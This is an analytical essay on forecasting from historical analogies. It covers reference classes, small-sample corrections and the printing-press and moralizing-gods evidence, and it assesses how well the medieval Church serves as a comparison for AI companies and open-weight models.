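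Neither test involved slow institutional change. A strike or a takeover bid usually ends within months in a decision that everyone can identify, and the experts forecasting the eight conflicts chose from a short list of decisions. An institution can take generations to decline, and historians may disagree about whether it did. Forecasters also cannot meet the condition behind the 60 per cent, because nobody alive has direct experience of events such as the dissolution of medieval monasteries. The procedure is still worth following because it makes a forecaster consider several cases and state how they lead to the forecast, but its success rate in labour disputes is weak evidence of how well it would work over fifty years.

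### How a biased list survives a careful procedure

Green later applied the method to climate change in *The Global Warming Alarm* (2011), and the result shows how much the conclusion depends on which cases are chosen. Green started with 71 proposed analogies and kept 26. An alarm qualified if it rested on forecasts that human effects on the environment would cause human catastrophe, had the support of experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. Green judged that none of the 26 forecasts had been accurate. Governments had acted in 23 of the cases, and Green judged the action harmful in 20 of those. Green therefore predicted that the alarm over global warming would also lead to harm.

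In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles to contextualize*, the statistician Gelman (2013) liked the general approach and checked the two cases he knew something about. One was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. It was coded −1, meaning that the effect was the opposite of the forecast, as if radon prevented lung cancer. As Gelman understood it, radon causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. The other case was the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer. It was also coded −1, but should have been 0 because the consensus is that wiring has no effect. A commenter on Gelman's post recoded the radon forecast as accurate and the effect of the policy as uncertain instead of harmful. Another noticed that none of the 26 forecasts was coded "accurate".

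If every case on the list is a false alarm, any rule for combining the cases will forecast another false alarm. Green and Armstrong may have helped produce such a list by asking experts for past situations that involved "widespread alarm", because people are probably more likely to remember a warning as an alarm if it turned out to be wrong. Similarly, someone who asks historians for "institutions that became too powerful" will mostly hear about the ones whose power a ruler later reduced. A neutral request would describe what the institution held and leave out what became of it.

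### A worked example

Suppose the question is whether AI companies will lose control of the strongest models once a government tries to take it. A simple rule is to choose cases in which a non-state body controlled something rulers needed. The outcome to record is whether the body lost that control within fifty years of the ruler's first formal attempt to curb it. Researchers must write down both definitions before they look up how the cases ended.

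Here is how the rule might apply to eight cases. The Knights Templar were a military religious order that also provided banking, the Hanseatic merchants came from a league of mostly German trading towns, and AT&T was the dominant American telephone company.

| Case | What rulers needed | First formal attempt to curb it | Lost within fifty years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist monasteries in Tang China | Untaxed land, labour and metal | 842–845, Emperor Wuzong's suppression | Yes (doubtful): thousands closed in 845, but the next emperor began to reverse the policy in 846 |
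| Church courts in England | Authority over the clergy, who included many royal officials | 1164, Henry II's Constitutions of Clarendon | No: Henry gave way on most criminal cases in 1176 |
| Knights Templar in France | Credit and help with the royal treasury | 1307, mass arrests | Yes: the pope dissolved the order in 1312 |
| Hanseatic merchants in England | Timber, grain and other Baltic goods | 1468, arrests and seizure of goods | No: a treaty restored their privileges in 1474 |
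| English monasteries | Land and income | 1536, act closing the smaller houses | Yes (doubtful): the last one closed in 1540, but a law of 1279 had already restricted gifts of land to them |
| Dutch East India Company | Asian trade, ports and forts | 1795–96, a new government removed the directors | Yes: the charter lapsed at the end of 1799 and the state took over |
| Hudson's Bay Company | A large part of what is now Canada | 1857, parliamentary inquiry | Yes (doubtful): it gave up the territory by 1870, but Parliament had already held an inquiry in 1749 |
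| AT&T | The telephone network | 1913, federal antitrust suit | No: it stayed dominant until its break-up in 1984 |

Five of the eight bodies lost their power, a raw frequency of 5/8, or about 0.63. Raw frequencies are unreliable in small samples. If all eight had lost power, the raw frequency would be 1, which would imply that a ninth body could not keep its power. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of cases and k is the number in which the outcome occurred. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary body that lost power and one that kept it. The estimate here is 6/10, or 0.6, and it would have been 0.9 if all eight had lost power.

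The three doubtful codings are all "yes" at present, so correcting them can only lower the estimate. If the law of 1279 was the first formal attempt to curb the English monasteries, they held out for 261 years, so their coding becomes "no" and the estimate falls to 5/10. If the Hudson's Bay Company and the Chinese monasteries also become "no", it falls to 3/10. Recoding these three cases alone would change the forecast from the companies probably losing their power to probably keeping it.

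Changing the rule has a similar effect. With a limit of a hundred years instead of fifty, AT&T becomes a "yes" and the estimate rises to 0.7. If only chartered trading companies count, two cases remain, both "yes", and the estimate is 3/4. Adding the English East India Company, which still governed much of India fifty years after Parliament's first regulating act, lowers it to 3/5. An honest forecaster would report the whole range and say which definitions produce each end.

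Structured analogies could give a different answer from the same table. Many experts would presumably rate AT&T as most similar to an AI company, since it was a private American firm that ran a technology much of the economy depended on. If the closest case decides the forecast, the method would then predict that AI companies will keep their power for at least fifty years, whereas the frequency of 0.6 supports the opposite forecast. The procedure doesn't protect against bias if forecasters can choose between the two methods after seeing the results.

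Even a perfectly coded table would cover less than most people want to know. It covers only bodies that a ruler tried to curb, so it cannot show how often rulers try. It also counts every loss of power, whatever the cause. The Dutch company was deep in debt before the government removed its directors, so its fall is weak evidence of what a government can do to a profitable firm. Anyone applying the rate to AI also has to decide when the fifty years begin. The European Union's AI Act might count as a first formal attempt, but most of the companies it affects are American, and the EU does not rule them as Henry VIII ruled the monasteries.

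The choice of cases is also open to challenge. The list includes survivors because it would be useless without them, but nobody knows how many others a longer search would find. A forecaster with more time could start from a list that someone else made for another purpose, such as all the bodies that lent money to the English Crown in a given century, and code every one.

### When eight cases carry the information of two

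Danish and Swedish kings also took over monastic property in the 1520s and 1530s. Adding both countries to the table would give seven falls in ten cases and raise the estimate to 8/12, or 0.67. Ten cases would also look like stronger evidence than eight. But the English, Danish and Swedish cases are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because the monasteries all fell during the Reformation, when a religious revolt gave kings an excuse and allies. Had the Reformation failed, the monasteries in all three countries might have survived.

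Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of cases. Suppose that every pair of cases has the same correlation r, where 0 means that one outcome tells us nothing about another and 1 means that they always match. If each case has variance v, the average of n independent cases has variance v/n, because their individual peculiarities partly cancel out. Whatever the cases share does not cancel, and the variance of the average becomes (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The number of independent cases that would give the same precision is therefore

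n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With eight cases and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of cases is 8/(1 + 7 × 0.5) = 8/4.5, or about 1.8. Finding more cases of the same sort hardly helps, because the effective number approaches 1/r as n grows. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand cases would carry less information than two independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, eight cases carry about as much information as 4.7 independent ones.

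Eight yes-or-no codings are too few to measure the correlation reliably, so the forecaster has to judge it from what the cases have in common. Four of the eight rulers in the table were English or British governments, which shared a legal tradition and could learn from their predecessors. The Dutch and Hudson's Bay companies were both European trading companies chartered in the seventeenth century. The correlation across the whole set is certainly above zero, though 0.5 may be too high.

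Dependence between the cases widens the uncertainty more than it changes the estimate. If the eight cases were independent, and every rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, there would be a 90 per cent chance that the true rate lay between about 0.35 and 0.83. Scaling the evidence down to 1.8 cases lowers the estimate only from 0.6 to 0.56, but widens the range to roughly 0.17 to 0.91. A forecaster who wants to narrow the range should look for cases from different religions, legal systems and centuries. The monasteries of Tang China would add more evidence than another Protestant kingdom, despite the doubt about how to code them.

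## Checking the history before drawing on it

Someone can choose historical cases fairly and still reach a wrong conclusion because one of them did not happen as described. Most people who write about AI take their history from other people's summaries, which are often tidier than the events were. A reader with no training as a historian can still make three checks, in this order:

1. Find out who first made the claim, and how they could have known.
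2. Find out what specialists now think of it.
3. Look for a study that tested the mechanism, and not only the order of events.

### Did printing break the Church's monopoly on knowledge?

Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) draws lessons for AI from the claim that cheap printing "picked the lock" on information held by the "priestly and powerful". The essay compares openly published AI models to printing presses and concludes that governments should supervise what AI does because they cannot control the technology itself. People who use this history usually assume that the Church had a monopoly on knowledge and feared the press, and that the press broke its power.

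The belief that printing broke the Church's power dates from the Reformation. Luther called the press God's highest gift of grace. John Foxe, an English Protestant who wrote a history of martyrs, thought the pope would have to abolish printing or printing would abolish him. According to First Things' *The Typographical Reformation*, Foxe spoke for many Protestants who saw printing as a gift from God. These writers were close to the events but also wanted to show that God was on their side. They could see that Luther's writings sold well, with over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520, but not how the Reformation would have gone without the press.

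Historians have argued for decades about how far print caused the Reformation. In 1958 Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin thought that print had changed a great deal, but they called it "ridiculous" to make the Reformation the child of the press. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in 1979 that print was a major cause. Modern Reformation's *Inky Reformation* reports that some scholars now consider the arrival of print less momentous than their predecessors did, though still important. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that printed books played a crucial role in Germany when Luther first became famous, but doubt that the same was true elsewhere.

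The claims about monopoly and fear have held up worse. The economist Jared Rubin points out in *Printing and Protestants* (2011) that by the mid-fifteenth century the main intellectual centres were the universities, many of them outside the Church's control. The Church was also one of the printers' biggest early customers. It ordered indulgences, papal bulls, devotional works and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and many monasteries invited printers in. Most of the nearly eight million books printed by 1500 were religious works in Latin. Pope Leo X did forbid printing unapproved books in 1515, as Brookings notes, but by then the Church had been using presses for about sixty years.

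### A monopoly on salvation

The economists Robert Ekelund, Robert Hébert and Robert Tollison also describe the medieval Church as a monopolist, but of salvation instead of knowledge. In their 2002 model, the Church charged each customer according to what that customer would pay.

Suppose a duke would pay up to 100 coins for forgiveness and a farmer up to 5. The Church earns more by charging the duke 98 and the farmer 4 than by charging both the same price, because 100 would exclude the farmer and 5 would undercharge the duke. But customers who pay almost everything that forgiveness is worth to them have little reason to stay loyal, and a rival who charges the duke 50 will win him over. High prices therefore attract new churches. The model may also explain why civil rulers were interested, since the Church sold legal services too and rulers wanted a cheaper supplier.

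The model explains who left the Church better than it explains when they left. The Church had been selling salvation for centuries before 1517, and earlier reformers had failed. Rubin thinks Ekelund and colleagues have difficulty explaining the timing, but he considers their model compatible with a role for printing. The press made it cheaper for a rival church to reach customers, which could explain the timing. Even so, the duke in this story leaves because of the price, and he could do so without reading scripture.

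### Rubin's test of the printing press

Rubin collected data on 756 cities in central and western Europe, 178 of which had a press by 1500, and recorded whether each was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. A simple count does not support the theory. By 1600, 30 per cent of the cities with a press were Protestant, compared with 35 per cent of those without one. But printers went where the customers were, in large cities, university towns and the seats of bishops, and cities with bishops tended to stay Catholic.

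To separate the effect of the press from the effect of the kind of city that attracted one, Rubin used an *instrument*. This is something that influences whether a city got a press but has no other influence on its religion. Rubin chose distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg invented the European press in about 1450. The alloys for casting metal type were a trade secret, and Gutenberg's apprentices and partners carried it outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities tended to get presses first. The calculation has two stages:

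- press by 1500 = a + b × log(distance from Mainz) + effects of other city features
- chance of being Protestant = a function of the *predicted* press and the same city features

Those features include population, whether the city had a bishop or a university, and its distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where the reformers Luther and Zwingli were based. In the first stage, doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of having a press by about 12 or 13 percentage points. The second stage uses this predicted chance instead of whether the city actually had a press, so the estimate depends on distance from Mainz and not on whatever else drew printers to the city.

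The table compares the results with those of an ordinary regression, which controls for the same features but uses no instrument. The effects are percentage points added to a city's chance of being Protestant, and the ranges follow from Rubin's standard errors.

| Year | Cities used | Effect without the instrument | Effect with the instrument | Approximate 95 per cent range, with the instrument |
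|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 200 | 0.1 | 52.1 | 33 to 71 |
| 1560 | 361 | 9.4 | 43.6 | 19 to 68 |
| 1600 | 316 | 11.0 | 28.7 | 1 to 56 |

The two methods give different trends as well as different sizes. The effect starts at zero and grows without the instrument, but starts very large and shrinks with it. Rubin trusts the second pattern, and argues that places under strong Church influence had both presses and loyal Catholics, which hid the effect of printing. A shrinking effect also makes sense if pamphlets mattered most at the start and politics mattered more later.

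This is plausible, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on the instrument, distance from Mainz. Mainz lay in a part of the Holy Roman Empire where many small territories shared power, and cities nearby may have been more willing to change religion for reasons unrelated to printing. Rubin controls for region and for whether a city governed itself, and finds that distance from Mainz does not predict whether a city had a bishop, belonged to the Hanseatic League or grew quickly. Nobody can run the same check on things that went unrecorded, such as how many people could read before the press arrived.

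Rubin (2014), the published version of the study, states that a printing press made a city "at minimum" 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. In the draft, the corresponding figure of 28.7 was a central estimate, not a minimum, and the true effect could have been close to zero. A different statistical method, which Rubin reports in a footnote, gave weaker results overall and a negative but statistically insignificant one for 1600.

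The main estimates also use fewer than half of the 756 cities, because the method drops regions where every city had the same religion. That excludes Italy, which had many presses and stayed Catholic, and England, where the Crown chose the religion. Among German-speaking cities, Cologne produced the most surviving editions in the 1470s and 1480s, yet it never became Protestant.

Evidence about the pamphlets themselves is weaker. Among German-speaking cities, 43 per cent of those that printed religious pamphlets before 1530 were Protestant by that year, compared with 30 per cent of the others. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, and by 1600 it had disappeared. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran also find that the Reformation promoted the use of everyday languages in books and schools. The increase in German books after 1517 was therefore partly a result of the Reformation, and can't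 all be counted as evidence of how print affected the Church. Rubin avoids this problem by counting only presses that existed by 1500.

A longer version of the story adds that Europe grew rich because the Church lost its hold. The economist Davide Cantoni tested part of this using the populations of about 270 German cities between 1300 and 1900, and found that Protestant cities grew no faster than Catholic ones. Sascha Becker and Ludger Wößmann did find a link between Protestantism and prosperity in Prussia, which they attribute to literacy, but Rubin notes that their data include the countryside and that they found no clear link in cities alone. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found that cities with early presses grew faster. If Cantoni and Dittmar are both right, printing may have enriched cities whether or not they left the Church, and we can't use that growth to judge the benefits of breaking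 a religious authority.

### Did Ottoman sultans ban printing?

The Ottoman Empire often appears in these arguments as the society that resisted the printing press and suffered for it. You On AI Field Guide's *The Ottoman Printing Ban* claims that a coalition of scribes, clergy and sultans brought about a ban that delayed the press by centuries, and that the features that produced the ban are "identical" to those behind resistance to new technologies today.

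Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the claim that two Ottoman sultans banned printing to a rumour that began in early modern Europe. Ottoman writers adopted it in the nineteenth century, and historians made it standard in the twentieth. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz argues that the surviving sources do not support a ban, and that the claim arose as European scholars tried to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy.

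One early European report shows how a rumour of an Ottoman ban on printing could grow. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, quotes a passage saying that the Ottomans could not "be induced as yet to use printing", because they thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. The passage describes reluctance and mentions no decree. The historian John-Paul Ghobrial has suggested there may have been a narrower rule against non-Muslims printing in the language of the Muslim rulers. Pearse is unsure whether this is right.

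Later events also suggest that a ban was not the main obstacle. In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III authorised a press in Istanbul. His decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, yet printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the nineteenth century. If a ban had been holding back strong demand, printing should have taken off sooner after the sultan allowed it. This argument is not decisive, because the permission did not cover religious books, which many readers would have wanted most.

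Schwartz's work leaves open the possibility that a sultan issued a ban, since a decree can be lost. A forecaster who wants to use the Ottoman case should therefore record the ban as "unknown", a value that researchers can badly mishandle.

### How missing records decided a result

A large historical database seems like an ideal alternative to a short list of famous cases. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used one called Seshat for a 2019 paper in *Nature* about gods who punish people for wronging each other. Some psychologists think that belief in these "moralizing gods" helped societies to grow. As *Religion and Morality* explains the idea, people in a small group can see who cheats, but strangers in a large society can cheat unnoticed, and believing that a god is watching discourages them. If this is right, the belief should come before the growth.

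Seshat records features of past societies century by century. The paper covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years, according to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*. Whitehouse and colleagues scored each society's complexity from 0 to 1, using its population, territory, levels of government and other features. In the 12 regions with enough data, they found that complexity grew faster in the seven centuries before moralizing gods first appeared than in the seven centuries after. They concluded that moralizing gods appear only after a society reaches about a million people.

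Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, checked the data and code and found that Seshat listed moralizing gods as unknown or suspected unknown in 490 of the 801 observations, or 61 per cent. The code had changed all of these to "absent", which the original paper did not mention. Most of the unknowns came from smaller societies, many of which had no writing. Only one of the 12 regions, the middle Yellow River valley in China, had a known absence before the first known presence. In the other 11, the "first appearance" of the belief was the first record of it. In Hawai'i, that record dates from the arrival of Europeans, although the islanders had probably believed in gods who punished wrongdoing long before.

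An invented example shows how much this coding can matter. Suppose six regions all became large states in century 3, and historians have the following evidence of belief in moralizing gods. A question mark means no evidence survives.

| Region | Century 1 | Century 2 | Century 3 | Century 4 | Century 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ? | ? | ? | ? | present |
| B | ? | ? | ? | present | present |
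| C | ? | ? | ? | present | present |
| D | ? | present | present | present | present |
| E | present | present | present | present | present |
| F | ? | absent | absent | present | present |

If a researcher changes every question mark to "absent", the belief first appears after century 3 in regions A, B, C and F, which puts large states first in four of the six regions. If the researcher takes the same evidence but uses only the regions where it settles the order, A, B and C drop out. The belief then comes first in two regions (D and E) and the large state in one (F).

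The reversed result is also unreliable, because it rests on three regions that may have left better records for some reason connected with their religion. The safest summary is that large states came first in at least one region and at most four. We can reasonably guess at some of the question marks. Region F had no such belief in century 2, so it probably had none in century 1, provided that beliefs of this kind rarely disappear. This reasoning doesn't work for region A, because the belief is already present in the earliest evidence.

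### Retraction and what followed

Beheim and colleagues reran the original analysis with several standard methods for handling missing data and found that moralizing gods were likely present in much smaller societies than Whitehouse and colleagues had reported. When they dated each first appearance of these gods just one century earlier, the main result reversed, with social complexity growing faster after the gods appeared than before.

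Patrick Savage, one of the paper's authors, objected to that last step. In *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* (2019), he pointed out that conquest or cultural contact had brought moralizing gods to six of the 12 regions at known dates. Buddhism, for example, cannot have been in Japan a century before it arrived from the mainland. In the other six regions, a shift of one century reversed no results, and a shift of five centuries was needed to reverse half of them.

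Savage was right about Buddhism, but its arrival date does not show whether people in Japan had moralizing gods before it, which is one of the unknowns. Beheim and colleagues later left out the six regions affected by conquest or missions and found no significant difference between growth before and after the gods appeared. Moving the gods' appearance back by three centuries reversed the result again. They considered this a cautious shift because their model estimated that the belief began roughly 600 to 1,400 years before it was first recorded.

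The authors retracted the *Nature* paper in July 2021. Beheim and colleagues had posted their criticism in May 2019, but Retraction Watch reports that *Nature* took about 21 months to accept it. For two years, someone who checked only the journal could have cited the paper without learning how serious the objection was, so it helps to search for a paper's critics as well. The press release, Keio University's *Big data reveals coevolution of religion and society over 10,000 years* (2019), is still online under a headline announcing the finding, though it now carries a retraction notice.

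A retraction withdraws a paper's evidence without settling the question. In *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2021) published a corrected analysis and maintained that the largest increases in complexity come before moralizing gods. In a related study, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021) distinguished between absences they could infer and true unknowns. They inferred an earlier absence from a later known one only if no conquest, migration or close contact with another culture had intervened. They also ran the analysis without those inferred values.

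With either treatment, Turchin and colleagues found no sign that moralizing religion made societies more complex. On average, strongly moralizing religion arrived about 300 years after a society became highly complex. But they no longer thought that complexity produced the religion, because in their analysis warfare and productive agriculture drove both. The fact that complexity came first did not show that it was the cause.

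Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023), in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, criticised every stage of that work and consider the question unresolved. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Big Gods and big science*, replied that these critics had overlooked more than 400 pages of notes justifying the coding and tested the statistics with an unrealistic simulation. The same group was still answering critics in 2024, when Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues published *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward*. Someone outside the field cannot settle this dispute, so neither "religion made large societies possible" nor "large societies invented moral religion" is a safe premise for an argument about who will control AI.

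### What a careful reader can still say about printing and authority

The evidence supports a narrower version of the printing story. In the German-speaking lands, an early press probably made a city more likely to become Protestant in the first decades of the Reformation. The size of this effect is uncertain, and the press mattered less as the century went on.

Even this version needs qualifying, because printed arguments did not remove the clergy by themselves. The press weakened the Church most where someone with local power was willing to act against it. In Strasbourg and Ulm, the city councils took charge and brought in reforming preachers. Once a city had accepted the Reformation, the clergy generally lost their privileges and the Church its property. The outcome was often different where rulers opposed the new ideas. The Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555,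 and the French authorities violently suppressed Protestants for decades.

This changes the lesson that Brookings draws from Leo X. The essay presents his rule of 1515 as an early, if "ham-handed", attempt to supervise what a technology produces when nobody can control the technology itself. Two years later, printers in Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel were selling Luther's theses. The pope depended on local authorities to enforce his rule, and some of them preferred Luther. A government that tried to supervise the effects of AI would have the same problem wherever it relied on other governments for enforcement.

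## Comparing AI companies with the medieval Church

Even a writer who gets the history right has to say which part of it corresponds to which part of the present. Comparisons of AI with the medieval Church often go wrong at this step, because the people who make them agree that the priest has a modern counterpart but disagree about who it is.

### Who plays the priest

ashioyajotham compares AI companies, especially Anthropic, to priests because they claim special authority over a technology and act as its legitimate interpreters. The religion scholar Shipley, in *Why AI resembles a charismatic religious leader*, focuses on the AI itself, which can work as a charismatic figure without founding a church or gathering disciples. Keane and Shapiro, writing in the Spectator, liken people's response to AI to their response to gods.

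*Why We Need a Separation of AI Church and State*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, compares AI companies to the Church. Another post on the blog, *The Priest Who Hated the Printing Press*, instead compares AI to the printing press. The priest in that post is a Guardian essayist who had warned that AI was taking us back to the dark ages.

These roles lead to different expectations. Max Weber distinguished priests, whose authority comes from their office, from charismatic leaders, whose authority comes from their followers' belief in their personal gifts. A priesthood outlives any one priest, but a charismatic movement struggles when it loses its leader. So the company should be able to retire a model with little protest if the company is the priesthood, but users should object if the model is the leader. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, enough users protested that the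 company brought it back for paying customers. That fits Shipley's version better, though customers also protest changes to ordinary products such as soft drinks.

Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, found the same kind of disagreement in a survey. On 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the Gulf War began, they asked 122 psychology students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam Hussein was analogous to Hitler, then name the counterparts of Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President Bush in the Second World War. Many knew too little about that war to do so. The main analysis covers the 42 students who matched Iraq with Germany, gave some match for Kuwait, and chose one of the expected answers for both Bush and the United States.

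| | United States matched with the wartime United States | United States matched with Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bush matched with Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush matched with Churchill | 6 | 13 |

Of the 42 students, 34 kept the leader and the country together, but they split between two incompatible pairings. Their choice of pairing also affected other answers. Among students who matched the United States with its wartime self and found a match for Saudi Arabia, 8 of 16 chose Britain as that match, compared with none of the 7 who had already matched Britain with the United States.

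Both versions make sense, and they could support different advice. Churchill's Britain was at war long before Roosevelt's America, which supplied arms but joined the fighting only after Japan attacked it. Two people could therefore agree in comparing Saddam to Hitler and still disagree about when the United States should fight.

In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the war, all accurate but selective. After the history that stressed Roosevelt and American supplies, 11 students chose Roosevelt and the United States, and one chose Churchill and Britain. After the history that stressed Churchill and Britain, 11 chose that pair and two chose the other. The remaining two histories were meant to separate the leaders from their countries, for example by stressing Churchill's leadership and America's supplies, but 86 per cent of the students who gave clear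 answers still kept the pairs together.

People tend to produce a coherent mapping between AI companies and the medieval Church whatever they have read, so coherence is poor evidence that a mapping is right. A selective history can also change the mapping even if everything in it is accurate. Someone who has read about indulgences may look for a company selling salvation, while someone who has read about monks copying manuscripts may look for one preserving knowledge. A written mapping should therefore include the parts that do not help the argument.

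### Which similarities count

A full mapping can include dozens of pairs, most of them irrelevant. In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Gentner (1983) proposed that people carry over relations and drop attributes. A relation, such as COLLIDE(x, y), connects two or more things, while an attribute, such as LARGE(x), describes one. When someone compares an atom to the solar system, the listener infers that electrons revolve around the nucleus as planets revolve around the sun, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun.

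Listeners do not keep every relation. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Mass belongs to a system of connected facts about force, distance and motion, whereas heat plays no part in it. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations *systematicity*. In the priesthood argument, the important relation is a causal one that connects two others:

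CAUSE [WITHHOLD(clergy, scripture), PAY(laity, clergy)]

Robes and incense are attributes, so they don't count in the comparison. Neither does one of the pairs in flyingpenguin, which matches the coins that the Church minted with the tokens that AI companies "mint". In AI, a token is a small piece of text. Companies often charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes, but tokens can't be spent as money. The same list pairs the Church's law on usury with the companies' safety frameworks. This pair is worth keeping because in both cases an institution writes the rules for an activity it profits from.

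Systematicity explains why an analogy seems apt, but an apt analogy can still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so Antarctica is more like the frozen Mars of today than ancient Mars. But cold makes life less likely, so ancient Mars is the more likely place for life. Similarly, matching the Church's rival popes with today's rival AI companies makes the comparison more detailed, but it weakens the forecast that the companies will keep their power, because the rivalry damaged the papacy.

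The philosopher Mary Hesse set out the source and target of an analogy in two columns and sorted the rows using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The *positive analogy* is what the two are known to share, the *negative analogy* is how they are known to differ, and the *neutral analogy* is what we know about the source but not yet about the target. Any prediction has to come from the neutral analogy. With the Church as the source and AI companies as the target, the positive analogy includes restricting access for the sake of safety, the negative analogy includes the Church's compulsory tithe, and the neutral analogy includes how long people will go on depending on the institution that restricts access.

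Hesse required the rows within each column to be causally connected, and ruled out an analogy if the two sides differed in something essential to the cause. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid. Hesse thought this analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat is not conserved, because the theory of fluid flow depends on conservation.

According to the encyclopedia, the causal requirement is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction, but his guess was right. However, Franklin wanted his guess tested, and wrote "Let the experiment be made". Nobody can rerun the history of the medieval Church, so a forecaster who reasons from it needs to know the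 cause more than Franklin did.

The philosopher Paul Bartha turned these ideas into two conditions. First, the source case must show a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature someone wants to predict. Second, the target must not be known to lack anything that connection depends on. For the priesthood argument, this means explaining how control of scripture kept the Church powerful, listing what that explanation depends on, and checking each item against AI.

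Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones, and holds that an analogy works only when some particular fact covers both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon grow and join the advancing sunlight, and inferred that they were mountain tops. The inference was justified because sunlight casts shadows on the Moon in the same way as on Earth. Norton points out that Galileo could equally have used a person's head turning in lamplight as the comparison. Likeness alone was a poor guide, since the Moon's dark depressions look like seas but hold no water.

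The priesthood argument might rest on a more general claim, that people accept the terms of a sole supplier of something they cannot do without. If that is true, the Church is only one example and a town's water company is another. Anyone who can show that the claim holds for AI hardly needs the comparison with the Church.

According to the encyclopedia, Norton's approach offers little help when the shared fact is itself in doubt. That fact is usually in doubt in historical comparisons, so Bartha's conditions are a more practical place to start. Norton's question is still worth asking at the end, to identify comparisons based only on resemblance.

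### Control of interpretation

The table applies Bartha's conditions to the claim that AI companies will keep their power, as the Church did, because people depend on a guardian.

| Church | AI | Role in the mechanism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clergy controlled the sacraments and the approved reading of scripture | Companies control access to their closed models | Gives the guardian something to withhold | Match |
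| Churchmen warned that unguided reading led to heresy | Some companies warn that open release is dangerous | Justifies withholding it | Match |
| Believers feared for their souls | Customers may or may not fear a catastrophe | Makes people accept the guardian | Unknown |
| Most of Latin Europe had no legal rival church | Customers can choose other companies or open-weight models | Leaves people no way round the guardian | Mismatch |
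| Church courts could enforce the tithe | Customers can cancel a subscription | Makes the income last | Mismatch |
| The clergy had inherited scripture and could not openly rewrite it | Companies make their models and can retrain them | Limits what the guardian can do | Mismatch |
| Rulers often punished heretics | Governments might restrict open-weight models | Keeps rivals out | Unknown |

Counting the matches would be a mistake, because some rows matter more than others and the mismatches have opposite implications for the companies' power. AI companies are weaker than the Church because people have alternatives, but they can also retrain their models, which gives them a power the Church lacked. When Luther quoted scripture against the pope, the pope could dispute his reading but not change the text.

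In the medieval case, the people who were afraid were also the people who paid. Most people who pay for a chatbot presumably do so because it is useful, whatever they think about catastrophe. If fear helps AI companies, it probably does so through governments, which might let only a few trusted firms build the strongest systems. ashioyajotham describes something similar, in which a belief in existential risk makes "slowing others down" and shaping regulation look like responsibilities. This mechanism is plausible, but a medieval guild, which decided who could practise a trade, would be a better comparison than the Church.

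The same essay contrasts priests with "builders", who make progress by deploying a technology and learning from the results. It concludes that, historically, builders have produced breakthroughs and priesthoods have produced stagnation. Anthropic builds and sells some of the strongest models, so it belongs in both groups, and we cannot use the contrast to predict which outcome to expect from it. The essay's account of how such companies arise is more useful. OpenAI began partly as a counterweight to DeepMind, and Anthropic as a counterweight to OpenAI. Each came to believe that it had to stay at the frontier to have any influence over it. The comparison with a priesthood helps here because it shows how a company can gain power while sincerely caring about safety, which a reader looking only for hypocrisy would miss.

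### Open-weight models in the place of printing presses

If AI companies with closed models correspond to the Church, open-weight models seem to correspond to the printing press. Notes for a summit at the Millerman School describe open source as a Reformation with "vernacular weights, legible to all" and no intermediary between people and the models. Blaze Media compares closed code to a "digital Latin" guarded by a technological priesthood.

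A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them the way Luther's followers read a German Bible. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own researchers have described the strategies models learn as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The clergy, by contrast, could read Latin, and anyone else could in principle learn it. Someone who downloads a model gains the use of it but not an understanding of it, which is closer to employing a private chaplain than to reading scripture. The owner can also retrain the model and remove whatever rules the developer put in.

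Open-weight users also depend more on AI developers than printers did on Rome. A printer with a copy of the Bible could keep printing it without Rome's help. An open-weight model exists only because a developer paid to train it and then chose to publish it. Users can keep the models they have, but they depend on developers for better ones. The largest models also need expensive servers, so many people use even open-weight models through another company.

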